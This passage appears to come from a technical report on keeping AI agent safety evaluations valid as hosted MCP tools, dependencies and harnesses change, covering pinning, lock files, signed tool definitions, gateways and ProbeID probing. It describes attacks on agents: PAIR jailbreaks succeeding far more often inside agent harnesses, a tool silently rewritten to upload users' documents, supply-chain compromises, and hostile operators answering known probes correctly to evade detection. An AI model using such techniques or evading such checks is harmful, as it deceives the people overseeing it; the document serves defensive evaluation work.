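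Exact pinning was as safe, but it also stopped three harmless calls. Blanket approval let every call through, including those for the three public repositories. These six calls, of two kinds, illustrate how the rules differ but don't support broader conclusions. A broader test covered 32 releases of the four products. The profiles handled 29 of them without changes, and the other three, all DBHub releases with reorganised code, went to a person for review. In a small cloud deployment, the method typically added about 10 milliseconds per call when calls ran one at a time, a small fraction of the time a model takes to answer.

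The support agent's owner could not install this method on its own, because it requires the source code of both releases and control over the path to the handler, which the companies behind the three services hold. The method also protects only calls that are already waiting. Once the model reads the definition from release 1.3 and writes a new call, that call belongs to release 1.3, and the 300 test runs don't cover it.

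### A wrong value that raises no error

Some changes cause harm by altering what a tool returns. Suppose the database company improves its search so that it now returns the nearest match when a name has no exact one. A customer called Northgate writes in, and the agent looks up its settings. Northgate registered under another name, so the search returns the record of a different customer, Northgate Logistics. The record is correctly formatted and there is no error message. The agent quotes the settings in its reply, which discloses Northgate Logistics' data to Northgate.

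Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested how agents cope with errors like this. They took nine working e-commerce workflows from a company's internal platform, recorded them running on inputs from real logs, and picked 167 points where an intermediate value mattered to the result. For each point they prepared three versions of the record, with either the correct value, a plausible wrong value, or a visible failure. Ten models then took over from that point and tried to finish the task.

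| What the model received | Tasks completed, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| The correct value | 71.6–82.7% |
| A visible failure | 50.7–56.4% |
| A plausible wrong value | 27.7–40.3% |

Every model did worse with a wrong value than with no value. The models detected the wrong value and tried to deal with it in only 21 to 34 per cent of cases. Even when an agent detected the wrong value, it succeeded in 65.5 per cent of runs if it called the source tool again, and 38.7 per cent if it didn't.

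The damage depended on the type of error. Models kept 18 per cent of their usual success rate when a category was too broad or too narrow, such as "sport" in place of "football". They kept 61 per cent when the tool returned a similar but incorrect entity, as in the Northgate case. A wrong category may be harder to catch because it looks normal unless the agent considers the rest of the conversation.

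The researchers told three models to consider whether to trust each tool result before using it. GLM-5.2 then called the source tool more than three times as often, but the gains in completed tasks were modest, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks than before.

RITE is easier than a real tool change in one important respect, because the agent could always get the correct value by calling the tool again. A rewritten handler would normally return the same wrong value each time. RITE is harder in another respect, because the researchers chose values that mattered to the result, and many values a tool returns don't. They also measured completed tasks, which can hide or exaggerate harm. In a small experiment by Chen and colleagues, corrupted tool values contaminated 15 of 16 tasks, but the task-success score did not reflect the contamination.

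### How far the surrounding software alters measured safety

Several studies from 2026 keep the model fixed, change the scaffold around it and measure safety. They show that a safety result for one configuration guarantees little about another. Replacing a scaffold is a much bigger change than updating one tool, so the studies' figures don't estimate the effect of an update.

*HarnessRisk* (2026) covers 14 combinations of model and harness, and attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often in one harness as in another. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models on their own with the same models inside five science agents. An automated attack called PAIR, which keeps adapting its prompts, got GPT-5.5 to comply with 2 per cent of harmful requests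 on its own and 38 to 60 per cent inside the agents. In one comparison, though, an agent called CACTUS lowered the rate by 20 points.

Changing the harness made less difference when models had to follow ordinary business rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measures how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination. Average accuracy across the models ranged only from 87.3 to 92.1 per cent, depending on the harness. Qwen3.8-flash-next varied more, from 82.1 per cent when it had to find the policy through a search tool to 93.6 per cent when a reviewer checked its work. The harness had no significant effect on another model. With this many cases, the evidence that harnesses affect models differently was suggestive but not conclusive.

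*V³AST-Bench* reports that, for coding agents, the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones.

The largest of these studies shows that part of an apparent change in safety can come from how safety is measured. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models on questions about bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it from 75.9 to 68.6 per cent. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers.

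Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and splitting them up usually meant that the separate copies didn't see the answer options. When Gringras put the options back, four of the five models tested recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the loss, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none. Much of the loss therefore came from changes to the questions rather than from the models becoming less safe.

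Averages also hid opposite effects. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A deployer therefore can't subtract another system's figure from its own result as a safety margin, because even the direction of the effect may differ.

### The missing test of a real update

No published study appears to have measured how often an agent takes prohibited actions before and after a real update to a hosted tool. So the evidence that such updates overturn safety conclusions is indirect. Kim and Kang ran real releases but measured what particular calls do, not how often an agent makes them. Liu and colleagues ran real past versions but scored task success.

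Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the closest study in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. They studied agents built on the open model Qwen3-32B that rewrite their own memory, prompts, skills and tools as they gain experience. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the agent was safe and still did the job in the first three cases, then checked whether it stayed safe with both.

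Updates that are harmless alone can cause a safety violation when combined. For example, suppose one update adds a user, Bob, to a group with access to the company's bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the list that the group can open. Together they give Bob access to an account that nobody meant him to have. On a set of banking tasks, 22 of 157 pairs of updates led to a violation. On two broader benchmarks the counts were 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243, so the rate depends heavily on the tasks. On the banking tasks, 15 of 138 sets of three updates were unsafe only when all three were present.

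These updates came from the agent's own software, not a supplier, and none was malicious. But the support agent depends on three services that update independently, and its owner might well test each new release with the old versions of the other two. All three tests could pass even if the current versions are unsafe together. To cover the agent in service, a test has to run the current versions of all three together.

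## Recording and pinning what was tested

The support agent's 300 test runs cover the versions of the three services that were running that day. The company needs a record of those versions to check later whether the agent in service is still the one it tested. It has to make the record the same day, because a hosted service may offer no way to look up what it was running last month. The record and the test results together form the baseline for later evaluations.

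### The record for the support agent

A short record might look like this, with the hashes abbreviated:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March, 09:10 to 16:40 UTC |
| Model | Name sent: a dated snapshot. Name returned: the same in all 300 runs. Temperature 0.7 |
| Instructions and scaffold | Commit 4be19c in the company's own repository |
| Tool definitions | Full text of all 31 saved, with one hash each (ticket-filing tool: 9f2c07) |
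| Server versions | Code repository 1.4.0; database 3.2.1; ticketing system gives none |
| Dependencies | Scaffold: lock file with hash 77a0d3. Three hosted services: unknown |
| Endpoint hosts | One host name for each service |
| Permissions | What each access token allows; 12 of the 31 tools enabled; no call needs a person's approval |
| Sample responses | 40 fixed requests to test data, with the complete answers |
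| Grader | Commit 0d5e22; uses no model |
| Test set and result | 300 requests with hash c81b5a; no prohibited actions; 20 attempts that the database refused |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text or file, and it changes if any character changes. Comparing two hashes shows whether a tool definition has changed, but only the full text shows how, so the company keeps both. JSON lets a server send the fields of a definition in any order, and a new order changes the hash but not the meaning. Sorting the fields before computing the hash avoids these false alarms. The company should still save the text exactly as the model read it.

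The scaffold should fetch the tool lists again after the last run. If their hashes differ from those taken in the morning, the 300 runs tested two configurations, and the 1 per cent limit doesn't apply to either.

Some entries are less reliable than they look. A server's version is just the label its operator chose to send. The company can't see which packages the hosted services run on, so it writes "unknown" instead of omitting the field, which lets anyone judging the evaluation see what had to be taken on trust. Only the sample responses show how the hosted handlers behaved. They should include error messages and any defaults the service filled in, and the company can later reuse the same requests as behavioural probes.

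The permissions entry is easy to neglect when there are few restrictions to list. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that 62.8 per cent of the applications it examined let the model run any enabled tool without approval and had no list restricting which tools were enabled. An assessor also can't expect to find this information in a standard place. In the same study, the most common name for an MCP configuration file, "mcp.json", appeared in only 30.7 per cent of the repositories that used such files.

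An assessor also needs to know that nobody edited the record after an incident. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a production system that vets MCP servers and keeps a hash-chained log. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. A deployer who controls the whole log could still rebuild it from the start, but giving the assessor the latest hash on the day of the test would expose the rebuild.

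### Version pins and lock files

Pinning a component means fixing it to one exact version. For software that the company runs itself, such as the scaffold or a local MCP server, the first step is to specify a release. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined setups for AI coding agents and found that, of the 1,063 that configured MCP servers, 24.5 per cent left at least one package without a specified version.

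Naming a release fixes only that package, and the packages it depends on can still change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found on a workstation in the company's lab. One server used 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its configuration named an exact release and nobody had edited it. The server's version number stayed the same, but 23 of its 69 packages changed, including the cryptography library and the MCP developer kit.

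The workstation started its servers with a launcher called uvx, which works roughly as follows:

1. uvx downloads the release named in the configuration.
2. It reads the release's list of required packages. Such a list often gives ranges, for example any version from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0.
3. It picks a version of each package, and of every package that those packages need in turn. According to the documentation of Astral, the company that makes uvx, the default is the latest compatible version.
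4. It saves the result in a cache and reuses it at later starts. Whenever it rebuilds that copy, it picks again, and any package with a new release may change.

One server on the workstation started 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a saved copy, but the cache had accumulated 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. Following the recommended installation can cause this on other machines too. For 23 of the 35 MCP servers Corelight reviewed, that installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build.

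Corelight counted changes in packages, not in tool behavior, so the 15 sets of dependencies may have behaved identically or differed in small ways, as Chen and colleagues' reinstalled servers did.

A lock file prevents this drift by listing the exact version of every package in the finished installation, direct or indirect. The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* describes Python's standard lock file format for reproducible installation. According to Pipenv's *PEP 751 pylock.toml Support*, the format also includes file hashes. If someone replaces a package file without changing its version number, an installer that checks hashes will reject it.

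A lock file works only if the installer reads it. One of Corelight's servers came with a lock file that included hashes, and uvx skipped it. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) describes a similar limit in npm, the main package system for JavaScript. An npm lock file applies only to the application at the top of the dependency chain, and a package can't pass its lock file on to software that installs it.

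He and colleagues also tested the common advice to pin direct dependencies. They reconstructed how the dependencies of many npm projects would have changed over twelve months, and counted those that could update without anyone's consent. Pinning direct dependencies reduced that number in small projects, but the benefit shrank as projects grew, and beyond about 498 dependencies pinning increased the number. npm normally looks for one version of a package that suits everything that needs it. An exact pin can make this impossible, so npm installs a second version, which may bring in more unpinned packages. Most other package systems don't install duplicates this way, so He and colleagues expect pinning to help only slightly in those systems rather than do harm. For applications, they recommend a shared lock file instead. In their data, 44 per cent of the GitHub repositories had one.

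Corelight then froze five servers. It pinned each to one commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and their installed packages always matched those recorded on installation day. This confirms that the procedure leaves no hidden update step, though the large number of starts adds little evidence because a server that never reinstalls anything has few opportunities to change. It doesn't show that the tools gave the same answers, since a frozen server can still query a service that changes, like the cloud documentation in Chen and colleagues' study.

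GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks for developers, has the same weakness. The security newsletter tl;dr sec points to research showing that an action pinned by its hash can still change through its dependencies. The support agent's test record should therefore list the packages actually installed during the test, not just the versions the configuration requested.

### Bills of materials and signed provenance

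A software bill of materials is an inventory of everything in a piece of software. *MCP04:2025*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends producing one for each MCP server and storing it with the deployment. The inventory should include each component's version, hash, licence and origin. When researchers announce a flaw in a library, a company can search its inventories instead of inspecting every server.

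The inventory describes a single build and doesn't prevent the next build from changing. Corelight's server would have needed 15 inventories in five weeks. For a hosted tool, only the operator can produce an accurate inventory, and the company can't independently check it.

Signed provenance is a statement, signed during the build, that identifies a package's source repository, build system and build procedure. The best-known framework for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Provenance helps protect against lookalike packages, because an attacker can't produce a valid statement that a lookalike came from the real repository.

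Provenance helps much less when an attacker gets inside the real build. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a widely used JavaScript project. SLSA (2026) explains how all of them got valid provenance. The attackers submitted a code change that TanStack's automation ran with too much privilege. Their code planted files in a cache that the release process later used, then stole its signing identity from memory. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository and build procedure, because the malicious packages had come from there.

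SLSA's third level would have blocked this route because it requires builds to be isolated from one another and from the signing keys, but TanStack's build met only the second level. Even at the third level, provenance doesn't show that the source code is harmless. The support agent's owner also shouldn't rely on provenance because the 300 runs don't cover a legitimate new release, even though its provenance is valid.

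### The case against freezing

Frozen software misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of those packages were important to security. He et al. found the same problem across npm, where projects that pinned their direct dependencies had more outdated packages and more known vulnerabilities. The difference increased as projects grew.

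A fix can change what an agent can do. The reference Git server for MCP has a setting meant to confine it to one repository. The developer rulestack (2026) explains in *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out of its…* that, until the release of 28 October 2026, a specially placed file could give the server access outside that repository. A company that pinned the server on 27 October would have kept the vulnerability.

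Freezing the configuration does not preserve the safety conclusion for long either, because the 1 per cent limit also depends on the requests staying similar to those in the test. Once a flaw is public, attackers can write requests that exploit it, and the test pool probably contains no such requests.

Never updating is therefore a poor policy, but letting a launcher update packages whenever it rebuilds its cache is no better. Zorz notes that a hijacked release may be online for only minutes or hours, so a server that rebuilds often has more chances to install one. In June 2026, a worm spread through MCP-themed Python packages and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants.

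The usual compromise is to freeze versions by default and update on a schedule, testing each update before it reaches the deployed agent. Astral documents a command that upgrades one package and leaves the others at the versions in the lock file, which keeps the difference from the baseline small. Docker pins each server in its MCP catalogue to a commit and handles each server's updates as a separate proposal. AI models review the incoming code for security risks, and a person makes the final decision. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and, when he finds one, updates the affected server the next morning with a change log.

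The security engineer William Woodruff recommends waiting one or two weeks before taking an update, according to tl;dr sec's summary of his argument. Security companies catch most malicious releases within about a week, so Woodruff estimates that the delay would avoid 80 to 90 per cent of such attacks. But it would also leave known vulnerabilities unpatched for that time. It makes sense to delay routine updates and apply urgent fixes at once, as long as someone reads the change first. Until the company has tested an urgent fix, it has to either run the updated agent on weaker evidence or disable the affected tool.

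### Signed tool definitions

Lock files don't apply to a hosted tool, because the deployer installs nothing. What the deployer does receive is the tool's definition, and MCP sends this without a signature. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to the protocol that would let clients check it. The name stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. Each provider signs its definitions with a private key, and any change requires a new version with a new signature. The client then works through these steps:

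1. It checks the signature against the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. It looks for an earlier approval. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
3. If the version is the same as before, it compares the definition's hash with the stored one. A mismatch suggests tampering, and the client asks for approval again.
4. If the version is newer, it also asks for approval again.
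5. It stores the version, the hash and the permissions that the user approved.

For the support agent, the person responsible for the evaluation should decide whether to approve a new definition, because a customer-service worker who wants to finish a ticket has a strong incentive to click "approve".

ETDI handles rollbacks poorly. If a provider presents an older version of a tool, the sample procedure in Bhatt and colleagues' paper logs a warning and leaves the decision to block the tool to each deployer's policy. Yet for GitHub's server, moving to an older version was the dangerous change. Deployers using ETDI should treat an older version like any other change.

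A signature also covers only the definition. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose owner later makes it search the user's documents for financial terms and upload them, without changing the version number. As a defence, they suggest that the signed definition include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests and answers it supports. The hash would reveal a change in the contract, but the owner could add the upload code without changing the contract, and the signature, version and hash would all still match.

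ETDI depends on wide adoption by providers and clients, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that managing keys and designing approval prompts will be difficult. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight MCP clients, developer kits and scanners, and found that none of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for fresh approval when a tool began to accept new kinds of input. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, says that the scanner mcp-scan pins tools, but Ameur and colleagues found that it hashed only the tools' descriptions, and stopped doing so in release 0.4.6.

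People tend to stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 MCP servers published between January 2025 and September 2026. Requiring approval for every changed definition would have produced 2,004 requests for existing tools, even though the study sampled at most 20 releases per server.

SchemaCaps reduces the number to 645 by flagging a change only when the new input format might allow something the old one didn't. For example, version 0.1.35 of the Desktop Commander server let the agent choose which shell (command interpreter) would run its commands. Every old call still worked, so a simple compatibility check would have accepted the change. SchemaCaps flags it because a rule written for one shell may not restrict another.

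A company that wants to preserve an evaluation can't save effort the way SchemaCaps does, because SchemaCaps ignores descriptions. The model reads descriptions and titles, so rewriting them can change what the agent does, and 807 of the 2,004 changes affected only a description or title. The company can instead save effort by reviewing each release as a whole. One server in the sample added the same two inputs to 37 tools, and a reviewer could handle that with one decision instead of answering 37 prompts.

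### When a remote tool cannot be pinned

The company can't freeze the support agent's three hosted services. It has five main options, and they differ in what they hold still.

| Option | What stays fixed | What can still change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the MCP server itself | The server's code, definitions and dependencies | The service that the server calls | The company has to maintain and patch the server |
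| Request a dated API version | The documented interface | The code and data behind the interface | Migration when the supplier retires that version |
| Use a gateway that rejects changed definitions | What the model reads | Handlers and data | The tool is unavailable until someone reviews the change |
| Negotiate a notice period | Nothing, but the company gets time to retest | Anything the supplier changes by accident or in an emergency | The supplier has to agree |
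| Drop the tool | The tool can no longer cause harm | The other tools | Lost function and a new evaluation |

The company has the most control when it runs the server itself. Bishop Fox, a security firm, advises organisations to keep an internal registry of MCP servers, pin each one and review it again before every update. If the support agent's owner ran a pinned copy of GitHub's server, the rollback that made repositories public would not affect it, because the privacy default was in the server's code. The pinned copy would not protect the owner if GitHub changed the default in the service that receives the request.

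A dated API version partly closes that gap. Some suppliers let a caller name a date and keep offering the interface as it stood then. They can still fix bugs behind it, which can change what a call does. Dated versions are most useful combined with self-hosting, because the company then controls the server and the supplier promises to keep the interface stable.

If the company can't host the server, it can send all calls through a gateway. Ameur and colleagues built a small one for local servers that compares each tool list with the approved one. If a tool has an unapproved change, the gateway hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it. The checks added about half a millisecond per call. The gateway in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* is already used in production, but it approves tools by name, so it would accept a rewritten definition under the same name.

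A gateway for the support agent should compare the hash of each tool's full definition and check the endpoint's host name, which Kraishan recommends that clients pin. It must withhold a changed tool altogether, because showing the model the old definition while passing calls to the new handler would create the same mismatch that exposed private code in the GitHub example.

In Ameur and colleagues' demonstration, a new handler behind an unchanged definition defeated every rule they tried, including strict pinning. A contract can cover changes the gateway can't detect, because the supplier knows when it changes a handler. The contract needs to define a change broadly enough to include defaults, data sources and rollbacks, or the supplier may report only new features. Suppliers will want an exception for urgent security fixes, and the company should then ask for same-day notice. An established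 supplier with paying customers might agree to these terms, but a volunteer who maintains a free server has little reason to.

Whether to keep a tool that can still change depends largely on how often the agent uses it. If a gateway holds the definitions fixed, the worst-case limit for a tool called in 6 per cent of runs is 7 per cent, as before. For a tool called in 80 per cent of runs, the limit is 81 per cent, which is useless, so the company needs a contract or its own server. Dropping the rarely used tool would bring the limit back to 1 per cent, but only after another 300 clean runs, because the model's list of tools would be shorter than in the baseline.

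## Detecting changes in hosted tools

Once the company has recorded a baseline, it can check whether the support agent's hosted tools still match it. No single check covers every kind of change, so the company should run the checks that use few resources continuously and the more demanding ones at intervals.

| Check | Cost | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare definition hashes | Almost nothing | New, removed or rewritten tools | New handlers, data and dependencies |
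| Compare endpoint host and reported version | Almost nothing | A new address; a release that the operator labels | Forwarded requests; unlabelled releases |
| Send behavioural probes | Dozens to hundreds of calls per tool | Different answers to the same requests, whatever the cause | Inputs that no probe covers; effects that never show in an answer |
| Watch live responses | Storage, and staff time for false alarms | Sudden shifts in the answers to real requests | Plausible wrong answers; slow shifts |

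### Definitions, hosts and version labels

The scaffold should compare definition hashes each time it fetches a tool list, before the model reads the list. Under earlier versions of MCP, the obvious time to do this was at the start of a connection. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, and Model Context Protocol states that tool lists no longer vary from one connection to the next. A scaffold that reuses a saved list has nothing new to compare, so the company should set its own limit, such as an hour, after which the scaffold fetches the list again even if the server gave the list a longer lifetime.

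Some toolkits now include this check. According to *ai@7.0.19*, the release notes for Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications, one function fingerprints each tool's description, input format and title, and another compares later tool lists with those fingerprints. The application has to store the fingerprints and decide how to handle a mismatch. The fingerprints leave out the output format, which a definition can also include, so hashing the whole definition is safer. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* recommends filing each tool's baseline under both the server's verified identity and the tool's name, which avoids mix-ups when two servers offer tools with the same name.

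Checking the host means comparing the address the scaffold actually calls with the one in the baseline. This would have caught the 370 redirected servers in Kraishan's census, if the client learned the new address. The version label is weaker evidence, and the documentation for Model Context Protocol's official Python kit, *mcp types*, recommends using it only for display, logging and debugging. A new label is a good reason to look more closely, but a server can also change while its label stays the same. *MCP-38* describes servers that load part of their code from another address while running, so their behaviour can change without a new release.

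### How ProbeID compares answers

To find out whether a handler has changed, the company has to call it. Chen and colleagues' ProbeID, published in October 2026, is the most thoroughly tested method for doing this. Chen and colleagues designed it for a harder problem than the company's, in which several tools have identical descriptions and an agent must find the one it originally trusted. It also works on a single known endpoint. The steps are as follows:

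1. **Record trusted answers.** While the tool is still trusted, ProbeID generates a bank of valid requests from its input format, up to 512 in the agent test, and stores the answers. Sending the requests a second time shows how much the answers vary on their own.
2. **Remove volatile fields.** It deletes fields that change on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers, then sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals.
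3. **Send a secret sample.** At each check, it draws *m* requests at random from the bank and sends them to every candidate.
4. **Compute a distance.** It scores each answer from 0 (same as the stored one) to 1 (completely different), then averages the scores. If one field in five has changed, the score for that answer is 0.2.
5. **Accept or abstain.** It accepts the nearest candidate if its distance is below a threshold and the runner-up is clearly further away. Otherwise it abstains, and a person or another program decides. With only one candidate, the threshold is the whole test.

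One comparison tested whether each method could tell a genuine tool from four altered copies with the same definition. Choosing by definition hash succeeded 20 per cent of the time, the same as guessing, while ProbeID succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Checking whether the answers were identical did equally well, so the benefit came from calling the tools, not from ProbeID's distance measure.

The company should write its own list of volatile fields for each tool. When the researchers added ten random timestamps and identifiers to every answer and skipped the second step, an unchanged tool appeared to be 0.73 away from itself. But deleting a field also hides any real change in it, and ProbeID's standard list includes fields named "id" and "date". If the support agent's database began returning the wrong customer's record, "id" might be the field that showed it.

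### How many probes to send

When ProbeID has to choose among several candidates, the number of probes must satisfy

*m* > (2/γ²) · ln(2*N*/δ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *m* is the number of probes that each candidate receives.
- *N* is the number of candidates, including the right one.
- γ (gamma) is the margin, meaning how much further from the stored answers every wrong candidate is, on average, than the right one.
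- δ (delta) is the highest acceptable probability of choosing wrongly.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A candidate's measured distance is an average of *m* scores between 0 and 1, so the probability that it is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2*m*ε²). With *N* candidates, the probability that any of the averages is off by ε or more is at most *N* times this bound. Setting the result equal to δ gives ε = √(ln(2*N*/δ)/(2*m*)). The right tool will be nearest if every average is within half the margin, γ/2, of its true value, so ε must be less than γ/2. Solving for *m* gives the formula.

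With γ = 0.2, *N* = 10 and δ = 0.05, 2/γ² is 50 and ln(400) is about 5.99, so *m* must be at least 300. Ten more candidates would raise *m* by only about 35, but halving the margin γ would quadruple it. The 300 probes are enough for a rule that always picks a candidate. Guaranteeing that ProbeID names the right tool instead of abstaining takes about four times as many.

The support agent's owner knows which endpoint it uses, so for each tool *N* is 1 and the formula gives 185 probes. The check then has at least a 95 per cent chance of accepting an unchanged tool, and the same chance of rejecting one whose answers have changed by more than 0.2 on average. A change of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the answers are completely different, or that every answer differs in one field out of five.

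Many updates are smaller than that. Suppose a new handler gives different answers on only 5 per cent of inputs. A random probe misses the change with probability 0.95, so 32 probes all miss it with probability 0.95³², or about 0.19, which leaves an 81 per cent chance of detecting it. Reaching 95 per cent takes 59 probes, by the rule of three again, applied here to probes instead of test runs.

The company's baseline contains 40 sample requests for 12 enabled tools, or about three per tool. Even if these were a random sample, three requests would detect a change affecting 5 per cent of a tool's inputs only 14 per cent of the time. Sending 59 random requests to each tool would raise that to 95 per cent and take 708 calls, or about 12 minutes at one call per second. The company could do this every night if it recorded answers to all 708 requests on the day of the test.

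These figures for rare changes assume that a single different answer is enough to signal a change, which works only for tools that always give the same answer to the same request. ProbeID's threshold allows for chance variation, which makes it less sensitive. Chen and colleagues tested it on 38 read-only tools with rules they had fixed in advance. On the 22 local tools with enough distinct inputs, it rejected every replacement that changed all the answers. When a replacement changed the answers to one input in twenty, 14 of the 22 passed even after all 512 probes, because the threshold still tolerated an average distance of 0.06.

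The researchers later tried a stricter threshold that allows nothing beyond the tool's own variation once ProbeID has sent the whole bank. With this threshold, ProbeID refused every malicious replacement that increased the distance beyond that variation and every honest update that changed an answer. Refusing honest updates is a nuisance for someone choosing tools from a registry, but it helps the company, because an honest update also means that the 300 runs tested a different tool.

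Not every check needs the full set of probes. One version of ProbeID checks the results after 8, 16, 32 probes and so on, and stops as soon as the answer is clear. On the local tools, it detected wholesale changes after an average of 8 calls instead of 512.

### Secret probes and partial rollouts

The company can send the same probes every night if the operator is honest. A hostile operator who recognises the probes can answer them correctly and everything else wrongly. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a fixed set of probes failed, whatever its size, when the hostile operator knew what was in it. If the operator can't predict the probes and answers a share ρ of inputs correctly, *m* random probes catch the change with probability 1 − ρ^*m*. In a live test with ρ at about 0.9, 16 probes from a secret bank caught the change 84 per cent of the time.

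A hosted server receives every probe, however, so its operator can gradually collect the bank. The company can delay this by recording a large bank and not repeating probes. At 59 probes a week, 590 stored answers for a tool would last ten weeks. The company can't safely add more later, because it would no longer know that the answers come from the tool it tested.

Updates that reach only some of a service's machines are also hard to catch, because a probe may be answered by a machine that doesn't have the update. If a tenth of the machines have it and it changes 5 per cent of their answers, only one probe in 200 will show a difference on average. The chance that 59 probes find the change is then 26 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if every machine had the update. Repeating the check over several days helps, since most updates eventually reach every machine.

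### What eleven weeks of probing found

In Chen and colleagues' eleven-week census, 7 of 59 tools changed their answers even though their version pins had not changed. The pattern of changes from one replay to the next differed depending on the cause.

| Tools | Cause | Distance from the first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | New weather data | One stayed at 1.00; the others moved up and down within a range |
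| One documentation recommender | A change in the service it queries | Rose from 0.10 to 1.00 by day 55 |
| Two file-system tools and one reference tool | Different error messages after a reinstall | Jumped to between 0.80 and 1.00, then stayed there |

A single check would not have separated these patterns. A company that keeps the distances from every check can see whether a tool jumped once, which suggests a new release, or has been drifting, which suggests changing data. These patterns are only a guide, because seven tools are too few to establish a rule.

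The census also shows that a bank with too few probes can miss changes. The researchers applied a pass-or-fail rule to the final replay, using at most 32 probes per tool, and it caught only three of the seven changes. Three of the four missed changes were in tools with only one recorded probe each, too few for the rule to reject anything. The fourth was in a tool whose answers already varied too much.

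### The agent test

Probes are useful only if they keep wrong values away from the agent. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 16 public benchmark tasks that use servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced the servers with versions that had identical definitions but returned some wrong values. Afterwards, they sent each of the agent's calls to the original servers to identify the wrong values.

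| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that received a corrupted value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that returned a corrupted value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
| Task success | 100% | 100% |

All three repeats gave the same task counts, and ProbeID never refused an unchanged server. Task success did not reflect the wrong values, perhaps partly because the same language model was both the agent and the judge.

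The nine remaining tasks received their wrong values from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has already created and named. ProbeID's generated requests used names that didn't exist, so the original and altered versions both reported that there was no such matrix. The other tool converts batches of units and needs a nested list as input. The generator could produce only seven distinct requests for it, and none used a conversion that had changed. For both tools, the measured distance between the original and altered versions was therefore exactly zero, and more probes of the same kind would never have detected the changes.

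Better probes might have detected the change. The support agent's 300 test runs contain thousands of calls with real names and realistic combinations of inputs. Probes drawn from those calls will cover what the agent actually does, whereas a generator working from the input format will produce many requests that the agent never makes. When a call depends on earlier ones, the probe should include the whole sequence, such as creating a matrix before asking for its determinant.

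The choice of comparison also affects the number of probe calls. ProbeID's graded distance needed 126,428 calls to reach this result. Checking for identical answers, with at most 32 probes per check, took 8,412 calls and left 8 tasks affected. That version was run only once, so the difference between 8 and 9 tasks means little, but the reduction in calls is large. The graded distance is worth the extra calls for tools whose answers vary, since a test for identical answers would keep raising false alarms on them.

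### Tools that keep state, act or report live data

The probe formula assumes that each answer is independent of earlier ones, which isn't true of tools that keep state. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a counter that adds one on each call and a copy that adds two. When all the probes shared one session, earlier calls had raised the total, so even the genuine counter failed to match its own record, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When each check started from a fresh copy of the server, ProbeID identified the genuine counter every time.

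Probing a tool that takes actions has real effects. A probe of the support agent's ticket-filing tool files a ticket, and a probe of the repository tool might create a repository. These probes belong in a test account that the company can reset. In such an environment, Chen and colleagues also detected a storage tool that had stopped applying updates to existing entries and a tool that had stopped checking passwords.

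A hosted service may not offer a reset, and its test accounts may run a different release from its production accounts. The company should ask the supplier about both. If the company cannot safely probe a tool that writes data, it has to rely on the other checks or on a contract that requires notice of changes.

Live data causes the opposite problem, because the answers change when the tool hasn't. On the noisiest weather tool in the 38-tool study, ProbeID's threshold was above the largest possible distance, so the check accepted a replacement that had changed every answer. Probes work better on data that the company controls. For example, it could create a few fictional customers in the database, never edit them, and probe their records. A change in one of those answers would suggest that the service had changed. For data that nobody can keep fixed, such as search results over all tickets,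 the company can still compare the format, field names and error messages.

These checks depend on the stored answers. If an attacker had already altered a tool when Chen and colleagues' method recorded its answers, the altered version would pass every later check. This is less of a problem for an evaluation, because the company wants to know whether the tool is still the one it tested. It can find out by comparing the tool with a reference recorded during the 300 runs, even if the tool was faulty from the start.

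### Watching live responses

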